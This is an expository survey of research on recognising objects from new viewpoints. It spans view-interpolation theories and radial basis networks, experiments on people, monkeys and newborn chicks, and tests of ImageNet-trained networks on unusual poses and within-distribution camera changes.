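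Curved surfaces are a further complication because different points on the surface form the outline as the object turns. This happens with an egg but not with a cube, whose outline comes from fixed edges. To handle curved surfaces, Ullman and Basri add two curvature values to each point's three coordinates, which raises the number of stored images to five for general rotations, or six if the object also shifts. The approximation often holds over a wide range of angles. Perspective matters less, since predictions for turns of up to 45 degrees were off by less than 3 per cent even when the camera's distance was only four times the object's size.

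Matching the points is harder than this arithmetic. The system must identify the same corner in both images. Ullman and Basri leave open how to do this efficiently when there are many candidate objects. They argue that people must have some way of doing it, because when two pictures of a car appear in quick succession, viewers see particular points jump from their old positions to new ones.

### Measuring similarity to stored views

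In 1990, Tomaso Poggio and Shimon Edelman proposed a network that does not contain any rule for rotation. It treats recognition as a problem of fitting a smooth surface to examples. Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, had compared learning to reconstructing a surface from its height at scattered points. Memorising the heights produces a look-up table, and generalising means estimating the height at a point where nobody has measured it. (Mathematicians call this interpolation when the surface passes exactly through the measured heights, even if the new point lies outside them.)

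In Poggio and Edelman's network, each point on the surface is a possible image and its height indicates how strongly the image counts as a view of the object. The network has one unit for each stored view. A unit measures the distance d between the new image and its own view, and responds with

exp(−d²/2σ²).

The response follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. It is 1 when the image matches the stored view exactly, 0.61 at a distance of σ (the width of the curve) and 0.14 at twice that distance. Networks of this type are called radial basis networks because each response depends only on the distance from a centre, here the stored view. The network outputs a weighted sum of the responses, and the system recognises the object if this sum exceeds a threshold.

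*View-based Models of 3D Object Recognition and Class-specific Invariances* (Logothetis, Vetter and colleagues, 1994) illustrates this with a paperclip object and four stored views. The inputs are the horizontal and vertical positions of the wire's corners. Training sets the weights so that the network accepts the four views and rejects views of other paperclips. Each unit responds to only a limited range of views, but the units' combined output stays nearly constant as the object turns and is well above the average response to 300 other paperclips.

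The distance d combines the differences in every coordinate, so a unit responds strongly only when all the corners are near their expected positions. A single corner in the wrong place can reduce the response almost to zero. That makes the network selective, but also vulnerable when part of an object is hidden. Logothetis and colleagues therefore suggest that a more realistic network would have units for parts of views as well as whole views. The simple version also requires each corner to be identified beforehand, so it does not avoid the matching problem.

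### A network with two stored views

To see how the output changes outside the training range, suppose the network has stored views at yaw angles of 0 and 60 degrees and the width σ is 30 degrees. For simplicity, the distance between two views is the angle between them. Weights of 0.88 make the output approximately 1 at both stored views.

| Test view | Angle to nearest stored view | Response of unit at 0° | Response of unit at 60° | Output |
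|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw 0° | 0° | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Yaw 30° | 30° | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Yaw 90° | 30° | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Yaw 120° | 60° | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Yaw 0°, pitch 30° | 30° | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The views at 30 and 90 degrees of yaw are equally far from the nearest stored view, but the output at 30 degrees is twice as large because both units respond and their responses add up, while only one unit contributes much at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, the output falls towards zero because no stored view is close enough to produce a strong response.

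How far the network can extrapolate depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would still accept the view at 90 degrees, but with a threshold of 0.8 it would accept views only up to about 76 degrees. Widening the curves also extends the range, but both widening the curves and lowering the threshold make the network more likely to accept other objects. Narrowing the curves has the opposite effect. With a width of 10 degrees, the output midway between the stored views falls to 0.02, and the network becomes a look-up table that recognises little beyond the views it has stored. Interpolation is therefore easy only if the stored views are close enough together for the width of the curves.

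In a real network, d measures differences between images, and equal rotations of the object do not produce equal differences. Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1994), in *Viewer-Centered Object Recognition in Monkeys*, simulated units with stored views at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees, using the orientations of seven wire segments as inputs. They point out that a unit's response can fall much faster when the object turns one way than the other.

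The network in the example tolerates pitch slightly better than yaw beyond the training range, but only because it treats all directions alike. Poggio and Girosi's more general networks also learn how much weight to give each input coordinate. Training views that differ only in yaw have different horizontal coordinates but the same vertical ones. Such a network can therefore learn to discount some horizontal differences but not vertical ones, so it might tolerate pitch less well than further yaw.

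### How many views must a system store?

Covering every direction takes many more stored views than covering a single axis. Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio report that Poggio and Edelman's experiments used 80 to 100 views of a wire object to cover the whole viewing sphere, which implies that recognition extends about 30 degrees from a stored view around any axis. Ninety views spread evenly over the sphere would be roughly 23 degrees apart. Basri and Ullman give a lower estimate of about sixty views for the same method, and say their own needs three.

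Both methods start with the same matched points on a wire whose parts never hide one another. Linear combination has the geometry of rotation built in, so it measures the distance from a new image to the whole set of views that the stored ones can generate. The Gaussian network measures the distance to the stored views themselves and assumes only that similar images should give similar outputs. It therefore needs more examples, but it can also learn tasks to which the geometry of rigid objects does not apply.

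None of the theories can supply an unseen side from the training images alone. An aligned model has a gap there, linear combination has no matched points to combine, and the Gaussian network has no stored view that resembles it. Riesenhuber and Poggio observe in *Neural mechanisms of object recognition* that even for faces, which are much alike, a frontal view of a new face contains too little information to predict its profile. Testing the theories against one another therefore requires something like a paperclip object, which hides little of itself from any angle. In *Psychophysical support for a two-dimensional view interpolation theory of object recognition*, Bülthoff and Edelman (1992) compared the theories' predictions with human performance.

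The table gives the predictions for an object whose training views all come from rotation about the vertical axis. The predictions assume that the system can match the points it needs and, for alignment, that it also has a complete three-dimensional model.

| Theory | Between the training views | Beyond them on the same axis | On a perpendicular axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Accurate | Equally accurate, perhaps slower | Equally accurate, perhaps slower |
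| Geons | Accurate while the same parts are visible | Accurate while the same parts are visible | Accurate while the same parts are visible |
| Linear combination, separate coordinates | Accurate | Accurate, but more sensitive to measurement error | Poor |
| Linear combination, mixed coordinates | Accurate | Accurate, but more sensitive to measurement error | Accurate, but often more sensitive to measurement error |
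| View interpolation | Accurate if the stored views are close enough together | Worse with increasing distance from the nearest stored view | Worse with increasing distance, possibly faster than on the training axis |

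## Tests of unseen views on people, monkeys and chicks, from 1987

In 1987 Irvin Rock and Joseph DiVita showed people smoothly curved wires, 2.5 millimetres thick, from one direction and later tested whether they could recognise them from another. Bülthoff and colleagues report that errors reached chance level once the wire was about 40 degrees from its familiar orientation. Almost no part of each wire was hidden, and people could see its depth because it was a real object. In 1989 Rock and two other colleagues found that people also have trouble imagining how such a wire would look from another side.

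Bent wire may be an extreme case. Martha Farah and colleagues filled in Rock's wires with a smooth clay surface, which made them look like potato chips. People then recognised them far better after similar rotations. A curved sheet hides more of itself than a wire does, so the clay should have made recognition harder if hidden surface had been the main difficulty. Bülthoff and colleagues suggest that the image of a more regular shape changes more predictably as the shape rotates.

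### Surprise views after practice

People hardly notice the angle from which they see a familiar chair. This seems to contradict Rock's results, but it may be because they have already seen chairs from many angles. Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker tested this explanation in 1989 with new objects, in three phases. People first learned to name three or four objects, each from one viewpoint. The objects had similar parts in different arrangements, so no single part identified an object. In the second phase, people practised naming the objects from a small set of other viewpoints. At first they were slower and less accurate the further an object was turned from the learned viewpoint, but after a lot of practice the differences almost disappeared. The third phase added viewpoints that nobody had practised.

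Response times and errors at the new viewpoints rose with the distance from the nearest practised view, about as steeply as they had at the start of practice. This suggests that practice had not produced a description of the object that worked from every angle, which would have made the new viewpoints as easy as the practised ones. Tarr found the same pattern with objects built from cubes, both when he turned them in depth and when he turned them only within the picture plane. Recognising an object after an in-plane turn requires no knowledge of depth, so the geometry of images can't be the only reason people are slow with unfamiliar orientations.

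### Between, beyond and across the training views

These results favour stored views over a viewpoint-free description, but they don't show how people use the views. Bülthoff and Edelman designed their 1992 experiment, which used two training views 75 degrees apart, to find out. A computer-drawn object rocked 15 degrees to either side of each view to make its solid shape apparent. People then saw single still pictures of either this object or one of many similar ones, and pressed a button to say whether it was the same object, without being told if they were right. In one version the two training views were side by side (differing in yaw), and in the other, one was above the other (differing in pitch).

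| Test views | Errors when training views differed in yaw | Errors when training views differed in pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Between the training views | 9.4% | 17.9% |
| Beyond them on the same circle | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| On a perpendicular circle | 26.9% | 21.7% |

Errors roughly doubled from the first row to the second, which neither alignment nor linear combination predicts. View interpolation fits the results best, and a network that uses it produced a similar pattern in a simulation of the experiment. According to Bülthoff and colleagues, people also show this pattern with amoeba-like objects.

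The averages exaggerate how much it matters whether a view is between the training views or beyond them. A view between them is never more than 37.5 degrees from the nearer one, while a view beyond them can be much further away, and distance alone makes recognition harder.

The results in the right-hand column also fit poorly with the simplest form of view interpolation. After training in pitch, people did better on the perpendicular circle than further along the training circle. In both versions of the experiment, they did better with new yaw angles (17.8 and 21.7 per cent errors) than with new pitch angles (26.9 and 35.1 per cent). A network can reproduce this if its designers give horizontal and vertical differences different weights. But a network that learned its weights from the training views alone should do better on the training axis in both versions, so people probably had the preference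 for yaw before the experiment.

### Depth that people saw but did not use

To check whether people relied on flat views because a computer screen gave them little else, Edelman and Bülthoff showed some objects in stereo, with a slightly different picture for each eye. When tested at angles up to 120 degrees from the middle of the training sequence, people had an error rate of 8.1 per cent in stereo and 14.0 per cent without it. Their errors still depended on the angle, even in the last session.

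Sinha and Poggio (1994), in *View-Based Strategies For 3D Object Recognition*, tested whether people recognize an object by its three-dimensional shape or its flat appearance. Six people wearing stereo glasses studied a closed loop of ten wire segments from one direction for 25 seconds. A second loop looked the same from that direction apart from depth, but had a different three-dimensional shape. Each test showed both loops for 1.8 seconds, and people had to pick the one they had studied. At one extreme, the second loop was shown from the training direction and the original from 90 degrees away. The researchers then turned both loops in steps of 10 degrees until the original was shown from the training direction and the second loop from 90 degrees away.

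Anyone comparing three-dimensional shapes would have been right at every step. Five of the six people instead tended to choose whichever loop looked more like the training picture, so they often chose wrongly when the original was turned far from the view in that picture. The sixth, a molecular biologist with long experience of viewing proteins in stereo, was right almost every time. Her score shows that the pictures contained enough information about depth and suggests that people can learn to use it.

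In another experiment, the researchers rotated, stretched or sheared two objects, then briefly showed people pictures of them and asked which object each picture showed. People made almost no errors when the researchers had rotated an object within the picture plane or deformed it in depth, but many more when the object had been rotated in depth. A system that checked the exact three-dimensional shape would have rejected the deformed objects. Bülthoff and colleagues conclude that people's success depends more on how much the image has changed than on what has happened to the object.

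### Monkeys with one, two and three training views

Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio ran similar tests on three young rhesus monkeys, which needed about four months of training to learn the task for one class of objects. A monkey first watched a target object rock 10 degrees to either side of a single view. It then saw up to ten still pictures and had to press the right lever for the target and the left lever for anything else. The monkeys got no feedback during the tests.

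In one session with a wire object, a monkey recognised views close to the training view, but its hit rate fell below chance when the object was rotated more than 30 degrees one way or 60 degrees the other. The rate could fall that low because the monkey treated anything it didn't recognise as one of the 60 other objects. Solid, amoeba-like objects gave a similar result.

The researchers then trained a monkey on two views of a wire, at 0 and 120 degrees, until it was right more than 95 per cent of the time. It then recognised views between them, although the middle of that range is 60 degrees from either training view, but it almost always failed outside the range. Compared with the human averages, this is better evidence that lying between two training views in itself makes a view easier to recognise. After brief training on the 60-degree view as well, the monkey recognised every view from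 −30 to 140 degrees.

Monkeys shown three views of an object, 120 degrees apart, could often recognise it from every angle around the same axis. Logothetis and colleagues report that about ten views were enough for recognition from every direction. Ten evenly spread views are roughly 65 degrees apart. Poggio and Edelman's network used 80 to 100 views, far more than the monkeys needed.

Tests near 180 degrees show whether recognition fails because a view is far from the trained one or because it shows an unseen side. For some wires, the monkeys' hit rate fell beyond 30 degrees and rose again near 180 degrees. The segments of these wires did not cover one another, so the back view was a mirror image of the front view, and monkeys, like people, readily accept mirror images. Recognition of the solid objects never recovered near 180 degrees, because the back was a different surface that the monkeys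 had not seen.

### Cells that respond to one view

In 1995 Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio reported in *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys* that some brain cells behave much like the units in a view-interpolation network. They recorded from single cells in the inferior temporal cortex while trained monkeys performed the recognition task. Monkeys with damage to this area have severe trouble recognising objects but keep their basic visual abilities.

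Many cells responded most to one view of a previously unfamiliar object, and their response declined gradually as the object rotated away from that view. For some objects, different cells responded most to different views. A few cells also responded to the mirror-image view, and a very small number responded to an object from any angle. The researchers found no cells that responded selectively to a view the monkey consistently failed to recognise. Booth and Rolls (1998) describe the hypothesis that the brain builds view-independent responses by associating the outputs of cells tuned to different views of the same individual.

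The cells tolerated changes in position and size much better than rotation in depth. Although a monkey had seen an object at only one position and one size, a typical cell still preferred that object when it moved about 2 degrees of visual angle in any direction, or when its size doubled or halved. The cells tolerated rotation in depth over an average of 42 degrees. That figure is probably too high for a single view, because the object had rocked 15 degrees to either side during training.

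### A model with pooling for position and stored views for rotation

In 1999 Riesenhuber and Poggio proposed a network to explain why training on one view could give considerable tolerance to changes in position and size but little to rotation. Like Fukushima's neocognitron, it alternates between layers that combine features and layers that pool them, but it pools over size as well as position. Each unit in the top layer compares all the pooled responses with those produced by one stored view.

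The pooling units pass on the strongest response they receive instead of adding up all the responses. If an object grows in the image, more of a pooling unit's inputs become active, so their sum rises even though the feature is the same, but their maximum stays almost constant. A second object nearby also disturbs the maximum less than the sum, as long as it activates the inputs less strongly than the first.

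Riesenhuber and Poggio gave the network one view each of 21 paperclip objects, with a separate top unit for each. They counted a unit as tolerant of a change as long as it responded more strongly to its own object than to any of 60 others. On average, units tolerated shifts across a range of 4.6 degrees of visual angle and a roughly fourfold range of sizes, about the same as the monkeys' cells. They tolerated rotation in depth across a range of 31 degrees. Five of the 21 units also responded to views close to the mirror image.

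The network has no mechanism for rotation, so its tolerance of 31 degrees comes from the gradual change in image features as an object turns. Pooling could not extend the range much further from a single view, because the effect of a turn on the image depends on depth. To recognise an object from all sides, the network needs several stored views of it and another unit that combines them. The comparison with real cells is weaker evidence about learning, because Riesenhuber and Poggio built the pooling in and let the network learn only at the top.

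### Charm bracelets and distinctive parts

Irving Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein objected in 1993 that bent wires are a poor guide to ordinary recognition because they differ only in lengths and angles. They made ten "charm bracelets" by adding a different geon, such as a brick or a cone, to each of ten paperclip-like objects. People studied one bracelet from one view and then saw 20 pictures, some of which showed the same bracelet turned by up to 60 degrees. Biederman and Bar (1999) report in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects* that response times hardly depended on the angle. The slope was about 5,000 degrees per second, so a 60-degree turn added roughly 12 milliseconds.

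Tarr and Bülthoff replied in 1995 that people in this experiment knew which object to look for and had only a few alternatives to rule out, so they could search for the one distinctive part. They argued that a brick or a cone would rarely be unique to one object outside the laboratory. Biederman and Gerhardstein accepted that people used the distinctive parts, but regarded this as the normal way to recognise objects. The monkey experiments partly support this view, because monkeys recognised a wire from all angles when it had a conspicuous feature, such as a sharp bend or a closed loop.

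Biederman and Bar designed an experiment to answer Tarr and Bülthoff's objection. People saw two unfamiliar two-part objects in quick succession, with no training and no hint of how they might differ, and judged whether they were the same. Some pairs differed in a property that rotation hardly affects, such as whether a part was straight or curved, and some differed in a measurement, such as a part's proportions. The researchers chose the differences so that both kinds were, on average, equally easy to notice when the objects faced the same way. When the second object was turned by an average of 57 degrees, people could still detect the first kind fairly well. They detected differences in measurement less often than chance, presumably because they attributed most of them to the rotation.

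This is good evidence that people don't need practice to recognise some shapes from a new angle. It is weaker evidence about unseen sides, because Biederman and Bar chose rotations that kept the same parts identifiable.

The dispute was hard to settle because the two sides used different objects. Tjan and Legge (*The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, 1998) observe that researchers had no measure of how strongly recognition of a set of objects would depend on viewpoint in a given task. A large viewpoint effect with wires and a small one with charm bracelets could therefore be due to differences between the objects, even if people recognised both in the same way.

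### Why naming the category hides the effect

Monkeys that failed to recognise wire objects turned by 40 degrees recognised a teapot and other common objects from every angle tested, without first studying them. They only had to tell each object from other common objects or simple geometrical shapes, not one teapot from another, so they could identify the teapot by its spout and handle.

Category tests can also hide the effect because people have seen similar objects before. Someone who has seen hundreds of cups already has examples from most directions, so a new view of a cup is probably close to one of them. Equal performance at every angle could therefore come from many stored views, as it did during practice in Tarr and Pinker's experiment, as easily as from a single description that doesn't depend on viewpoint. So Bülthoff and colleagues regard category-naming tests with familiar objects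 as weak evidence about what people store.

Viewpoint still has some effect when people recognize an object's category. Stephen Palmer, Eleanor Rosch and Paul Chase found in 1981 that people consistently rated one or two views of a familiar object as better than the rest. The researchers called these canonical views. People named objects fastest from these views and more slowly as the objects turned away from them. They made few errors even with the worst views, so measuring only accuracy would have revealed almost no effect.

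Canonical views depend on more than how often people see them. Edelman and Bülthoff showed people every view of some new wire objects equally often, and some views were still easier to recognise than others. The differences in response time between views shrank in the second session, but the pattern of errors stayed much the same.

### Chicks raised with a single object

Adult people and monkeys have years of visual experience, which could have taught them how the appearance of objects in general changes as they turn. Researchers can remove most of this experience by testing newly hatched chicks. Chicks can walk and feed without a parent, so researchers can hatch them in darkness and control every object they see. Chicks also imprint: they become attached to an object seen soon after hatching and try to stay close to it, so researchers can test recognition without training or rewards.

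Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object experience*, raised chicks for a week with one virtual object, which turned smoothly through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, one screen showed this object and another showed an unfamiliar one, while a camera recorded how long each chick spent near each. Most chicks recognised their object from new viewpoints, and the group did well on all 11 new viewpoint ranges.

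In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) reduced the input to three still images, a front view and views 15 degrees to either side, which alternated once a second. They tested ten chicks with the object turned by up to 60 degrees in yaw, pitch or both. The chicks spent more time with the familiar object on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Six of the ten individually did better than chance, or five when the researchers left out the familiar view. The group did significantly worse than the chicks in the 2013 study, but the experiment can't show whether this was due to the smaller range, the smaller number of images or the jerky motion.

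Simple image matching does not explain the chicks' success. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the front, so it usually resembled the training images more closely than the familiar object did from its new angle. The chicks as a group chose correctly in 65 per cent of the test conditions, whereas a rule that compared pixels would have done so in only 20 per cent and a model of early visual processing in 28 per cent.

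Wood and Wood also found that the chicks did no worse with larger changes in pitch, unlike adult people tested with wires, but the chicks' scores were already so close to chance that they had little room to fall. The chicks also had to distinguish only two objects, so one distinctive feature might have been enough, as with the charm bracelets. They did worse from viewpoints that showed less of the object, possibly because those views hid such a feature. Most of the surface shown in the tests was probably familiar too. With a plain cylinder, only about 15 per cent of the visible width after a 60-degree turn in yaw would have shown surface absent from the three images.

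The chicks did need to see objects with surface features. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that chicks raised with line drawings performed at chance after more than 100 hours with them, while chicks raised with objects that had surface features recognised those objects from new views.

*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this learning from one object with the thousands or millions of labelled images that machine learning systems typically use. But a chick moving around its chamber sees its one object from many distances and positions, which amounts to a great many images. Researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber for *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) and trained convolutional networks on what a chick would see there.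 The networks learned to solve the same recognition task.

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) extended the comparison to vision transformers, with a similar outcome. These networks learned from the timing of images, without labels. Images shown close together in time usually show the same object, so a network can learn to represent them similarly even as the viewpoint changes. Chicks also rely heavily on the order of images in time when they learn to recognise objects from different views.

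## Networks trained on photographs meet unusual poses, 2018 to 2021

The chicks saw one object from a range of angles, whereas a network trained on ImageNet gets photographs of many different school buses or mugs, mostly from the angles at which people take pictures. A typical category has about 1,300 training photographs. Their variety helps the network learn what school buses have in common, which it needs for category recognition, but does little to help it recognize a bus from angles that photographers avoid.

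Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tested these networks on computer-drawn objects and on photographs taken for the purpose. The scores below are out of date because they describe networks released by 2021. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) tested newer ones.

### A thousand buses from the roadside

Suppose 1,300 people each photograph a different school bus from the roadside. Together they cover every yaw angle, at camera elevations from 0 to 10 degrees. The share of the viewing sphere between elevations a and b is (sin b − sin a)/2, so this band covers 8.7 per cent of it. The photographs cover the band densely, with three or four for every degree of yaw, but none come from the rest of the sphere. If everyone also holds the camera within 10 degrees of upright, the photographs cover about 0.5 per cent of all possible orientations.

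A school bus seen from the side is a long yellow box with windows and wheels, but its underside is a frame with axles and an exhaust pipe. If the photographs were taken evenly from all directions, about 190 of them would come from within 45 degrees of straight below, but the roadside collection has none. The underside is therefore an unseen side for the whole category, and adding more roadside photographs would not reveal it. A bus lying on its roof is different, because a photograph from the side shows familiar surfaces upside down.

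Real collections show the same bias, but less extremely. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) plots the yaw angles of cars in two sets of photographs and finds clear peaks around 0 and 180 degrees. In one of the sets, every picture is a street scene taken from standing height. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would photograph a television from the floor behind it. Photographers tend to choose views close to the canonical ones that people rate as best. The bias is weaker in video. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a large collection of frames from object videos, has only a slight excess of frontal and mildly elevated views.

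*Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) shows that objects tend to be centred in several popular datasets, as Azulay and Weiss noticed with ImageNet's terriers. Training on shifted images can partly compensate for this bias, but shifting an image does not show sides of an object that were hidden in the original photograph, such as the underside of a bus.

An unfamiliar orientation can cause errors even when the visible surface is familiar. In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), an operator rotated objects in front of a robot's camera while keeping the same face visible. The network failed at regular intervals, whenever a mug or soap dispenser tilted away from the upright position in which ImageNet mostly shows these objects, standing on tables.

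### Turning a school bus in every direction

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet categories, most of them vehicles, and rendered them against a plain grey background. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a network that classified 77 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. They first kept the objects upright and turned them through a full circle in 30-degree steps, at three distances. The network classified 83 per cent of these pictures correctly, partly because the researchers had selected models that it recognised well. So it could recognise objects from the front, side and back, which are views that photographers cover.

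They then chose all six numbers of the pose at random, three million times per object. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09 per cent of poses. It recognised the school bus in 3.5 per cent, the jeep in 0.3 per cent and the umbrella in 50 per cent. Changing the brightness of the lighting made little difference.

The 3 per cent figure reflects distance as well as rotation. Some of the random poses placed the object far away, so that it looked small, and the correct answers came mostly from poses near the camera. A test with balls suggests that small size was not the main problem. When Alcorn and colleagues put three footballs through the same procedure, the network's error rates were only 4 to 5 per cent. A football looks much the same from every direction, so rotation hardly matters. The error rates for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball were close to 50 per cent, though many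 of the wrong labels were sensible, such as "golf ball". The researchers note that the footballs' distinctive pattern, or more varied training photographs, might also explain their low error rates.

For a more direct comparison, the researchers took 100 random poses per object that the network had recognised. They then changed the six pose numbers one at a time, giving each 100 new random values while keeping the other five fixed. The table shows medians across objects.

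| Number changed | New poses misclassified | Typical smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% change in image area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

Rotation caused more errors than sliding, as expected from the geometry, but sliding still caused errors in more than 40 per cent of cases. Many of the starting poses were themselves unusual and the network just happened to get them right, so its answers may have been fragile from the start. The figure for roll is hard to interpret because the software applied roll before pitch and yaw. Roll was therefore a true in-plane rotation only when pitch and yaw were both zero. Otherwise it could turn a new surface towards the camera.

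Alcorn and colleagues checked whether the failed poses were missing from the training photographs. For a set of examples, they used a network's internal features to find the closest matches among all 1,300 or so ImageNet pictures of the same category. For the school bus, the garbage truck and the mobile phone, the closest photographs mostly looked quite different.

### Did other networks fail on the same poses?

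For each object, the researchers next collected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and showed them to two other networks trained on ImageNet. AlexNet misclassified 99.9 per cent of them and ResNet-50 99.4 per cent. These rates are less striking given that AlexNet also misclassified 99.7 per cent of random poses. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 only 10 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50 did so 28 per cent of the time.

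YOLOv3 provides better evidence. It is an object detector, which finds objects in a scene as well as naming them, and it was trained on a different collection of photographs. For the 13 objects it could be tested on, it failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong, but on only 19 per cent of those that Inception-v3 had got right with high confidence. The two networks therefore had trouble with many of the same poses despite their different training.

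Alcorn and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps in AlexNet's training set by adding 1,300 misclassified pictures of each object. The network's error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent, but it was still 89.2 per cent for seven other objects from the same categories. Training on many views of one object did little to help the network recognise others in its category, at least when only one object per category was shown this way. The network might also have learned to rely on the grey background or on some detail that distinguished just these 30 objects. *Objaverse* repeated the basic test with many more 3D models, each in 12 random orientations, and likewise concluded that networks were strongly overfitted to standard views.

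### Photographs taken to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. Such photographs are closer to what most recognisers have to deal with than computer-drawn objects on grey backgrounds. A phone app showed each worker an animated box with its front and top marked, and the worker turned the object to match. There were 50 possible rotations, four rooms and three camera angles (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees), all assigned at random. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees. The researchers kept 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, of which 113 are also in ImageNet.

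Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet pictures of the same categories. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same. In a preliminary test, seven people identified about 95 per cent of the objects.

This drop mixes at least three causes: rotation, background and camera angle. Barbu and colleagues tried to separate them by ranking the settings within each category from easiest to hardest for ResNet-152, then averaging across categories. The gap between the best and worst settings was about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for background and camera angle. But ranking produces a gap even when the setting has no effect, because accuracy varies by chance. With about 40 photographs per background room in each category, chance alone could produce a gap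 of more than ten points, so the breakdown is weak evidence of how much each cause contributes. Rotation and camera angle are also not really separate causes, since together they determine which side of the object the camera sees.

ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet pictures also show other things in the room. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared categories and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the published scores. When he tested both whole and cropped pictures with his own code, the gain was 20 to 30 points, partly because his scores for whole pictures were lower than the published ones. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27 to 70 per cent.

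So a good part of the drop came from clutter and from objects that filled too little of the picture. In the published scores, a drop of about 25 to 35 points remains after cropping. Pose probably accounts for much of it, but cropping doesn't remove differences in lighting or object design, so the remaining drop doesn't measure the effect of pose alone.

Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet photographs. Eight pictures per category raised its accuracy from 29 to 39 per cent, and 64 raised it to 50 per cent. On 11 other collections, eight pictures per category had typically added about 37 points. The slow improvement makes sense if the network needs pictures that cover the range of viewing conditions, because ObjectNet's 50 rotations, four rooms and three camera angles make 600 combinations. But retraining only the last layer also limits what a network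 can learn.

Later test sets change conditions one at a time. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) has separate sets of computer-drawn scenes for object pose, size, camera angle and occlusion. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) similarly uses photographs to separate pose from shape, texture, context and weather. In its tests, convolutional networks and transformers lost about the same amount of accuracy under each kind of change.

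### Errors inside the training range

*Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether missing angles were the whole problem by training networks on every angle. (An earlier version was called *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and Transformers*.) The team drew about half a million pictures of 3D models from 11 categories, 1,000 per model. They spread camera directions evenly over the whole viewing sphere, so no object had an unseen side. They also randomly varied distance, roll, lens angle, position in the frame and lighting, but kept the background and the objects' material the same. The test pictures came from the same ranges as the training pictures.

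On new pictures of the training objects, ResNet18 was right 75 per cent of the time and a basic vision transformer 58 per cent. Zhang's blurred network did best, at 82 per cent. Random guessing would be right about 9 per cent of the time. The errors were spread across the whole range of camera positions, with no clear concentration at odd angles or upside-down views.

The researchers then looked for errors close to pictures that a network had recognised. Their program started from one of these pictures, tried small changes in camera position and kept moving towards those that made the network less accurate, without leaving the training range. For ResNet18, it found a misclassified view near 71 per cent of the starting pictures, after moving the camera by an average of 1.83 per cent of its range. For the transformers, it succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, with even smaller moves. It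 succeeded least often with Zhang's network, at 45 per cent. Changes in lighting also caused errors, but less often.

These percentages come from a search for the worst case, and a random small movement of the camera would cause errors much less often. The ordinary scores alone show that interpolation can fail, since ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of new pictures that lay entirely within its training range. The plain material probably made the task harder than recognising photographs, where colour and texture help. When the researchers used another program to generate slightly shifted views of ImageNet photographs, they found similar errors in ResNet18 and CLIP, but they could not be sure that those views still fell within the training distribution.

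Madan and colleagues suggest that the errors arise because too few training examples lie near the border between categories. They demonstrated this with two groups of random number lists, one with every number between −10 and 10 and the other with every number between 20 and 40, so that any single number is enough to identify the group. Networks classified over 99 per cent of new lists correctly, yet until the training set became very large, the search found misclassified lists close to almost every correctly classified one. Going from 20 numbers per list to 100 raised the required amount of training data almost a hundredfold, and for lists of 500, ten million examples were not enough. They could not check the explanation directly on pictures, because the border between two kinds of object is hard to define.

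The half a million pictures cover the possible camera settings sparsely. The camera has seven independent settings, six for its pose and one for the lens angle. Dividing the range of each setting into three parts gives 2,187 combinations, more than twice the number of pictures of each object, even without changing the lights. The network can also learn from the 39 other objects in the same category, but only to the extent that they look alike from the same angle.

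## What counts as outside the training data, a dispute from 2021

Madan and colleagues found that networks can misclassify views from inside their training range. Yet networks correctly label most ImageNet test photographs, which were not used in training. Whether those photographs lie inside or outside the range of the training data depends on how one draws the boundary, which researchers began to dispute in 2021.

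The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation predates the 2021 dispute. Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, responded to reports that simple layered networks behaved oddly in a diagnosis task. They argued that the task didn't suit the networks, rather than that the networks were defective, because applications that require interpolation differ from those that require extrapolation. A year later, someone asked in an online forum whether a network taught y = cos x between −π and π would still give cos x outside that range. Armstrong (1993) replied that it almost certainly would not, and that the best one could hope for was a constant −1, the value at both ends of the range. He added that even good interpolation could only be hoped for.

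Everyone can agree on which values lie between the training values when a model has a single input, but not when it has thousands, as it does with a photograph.

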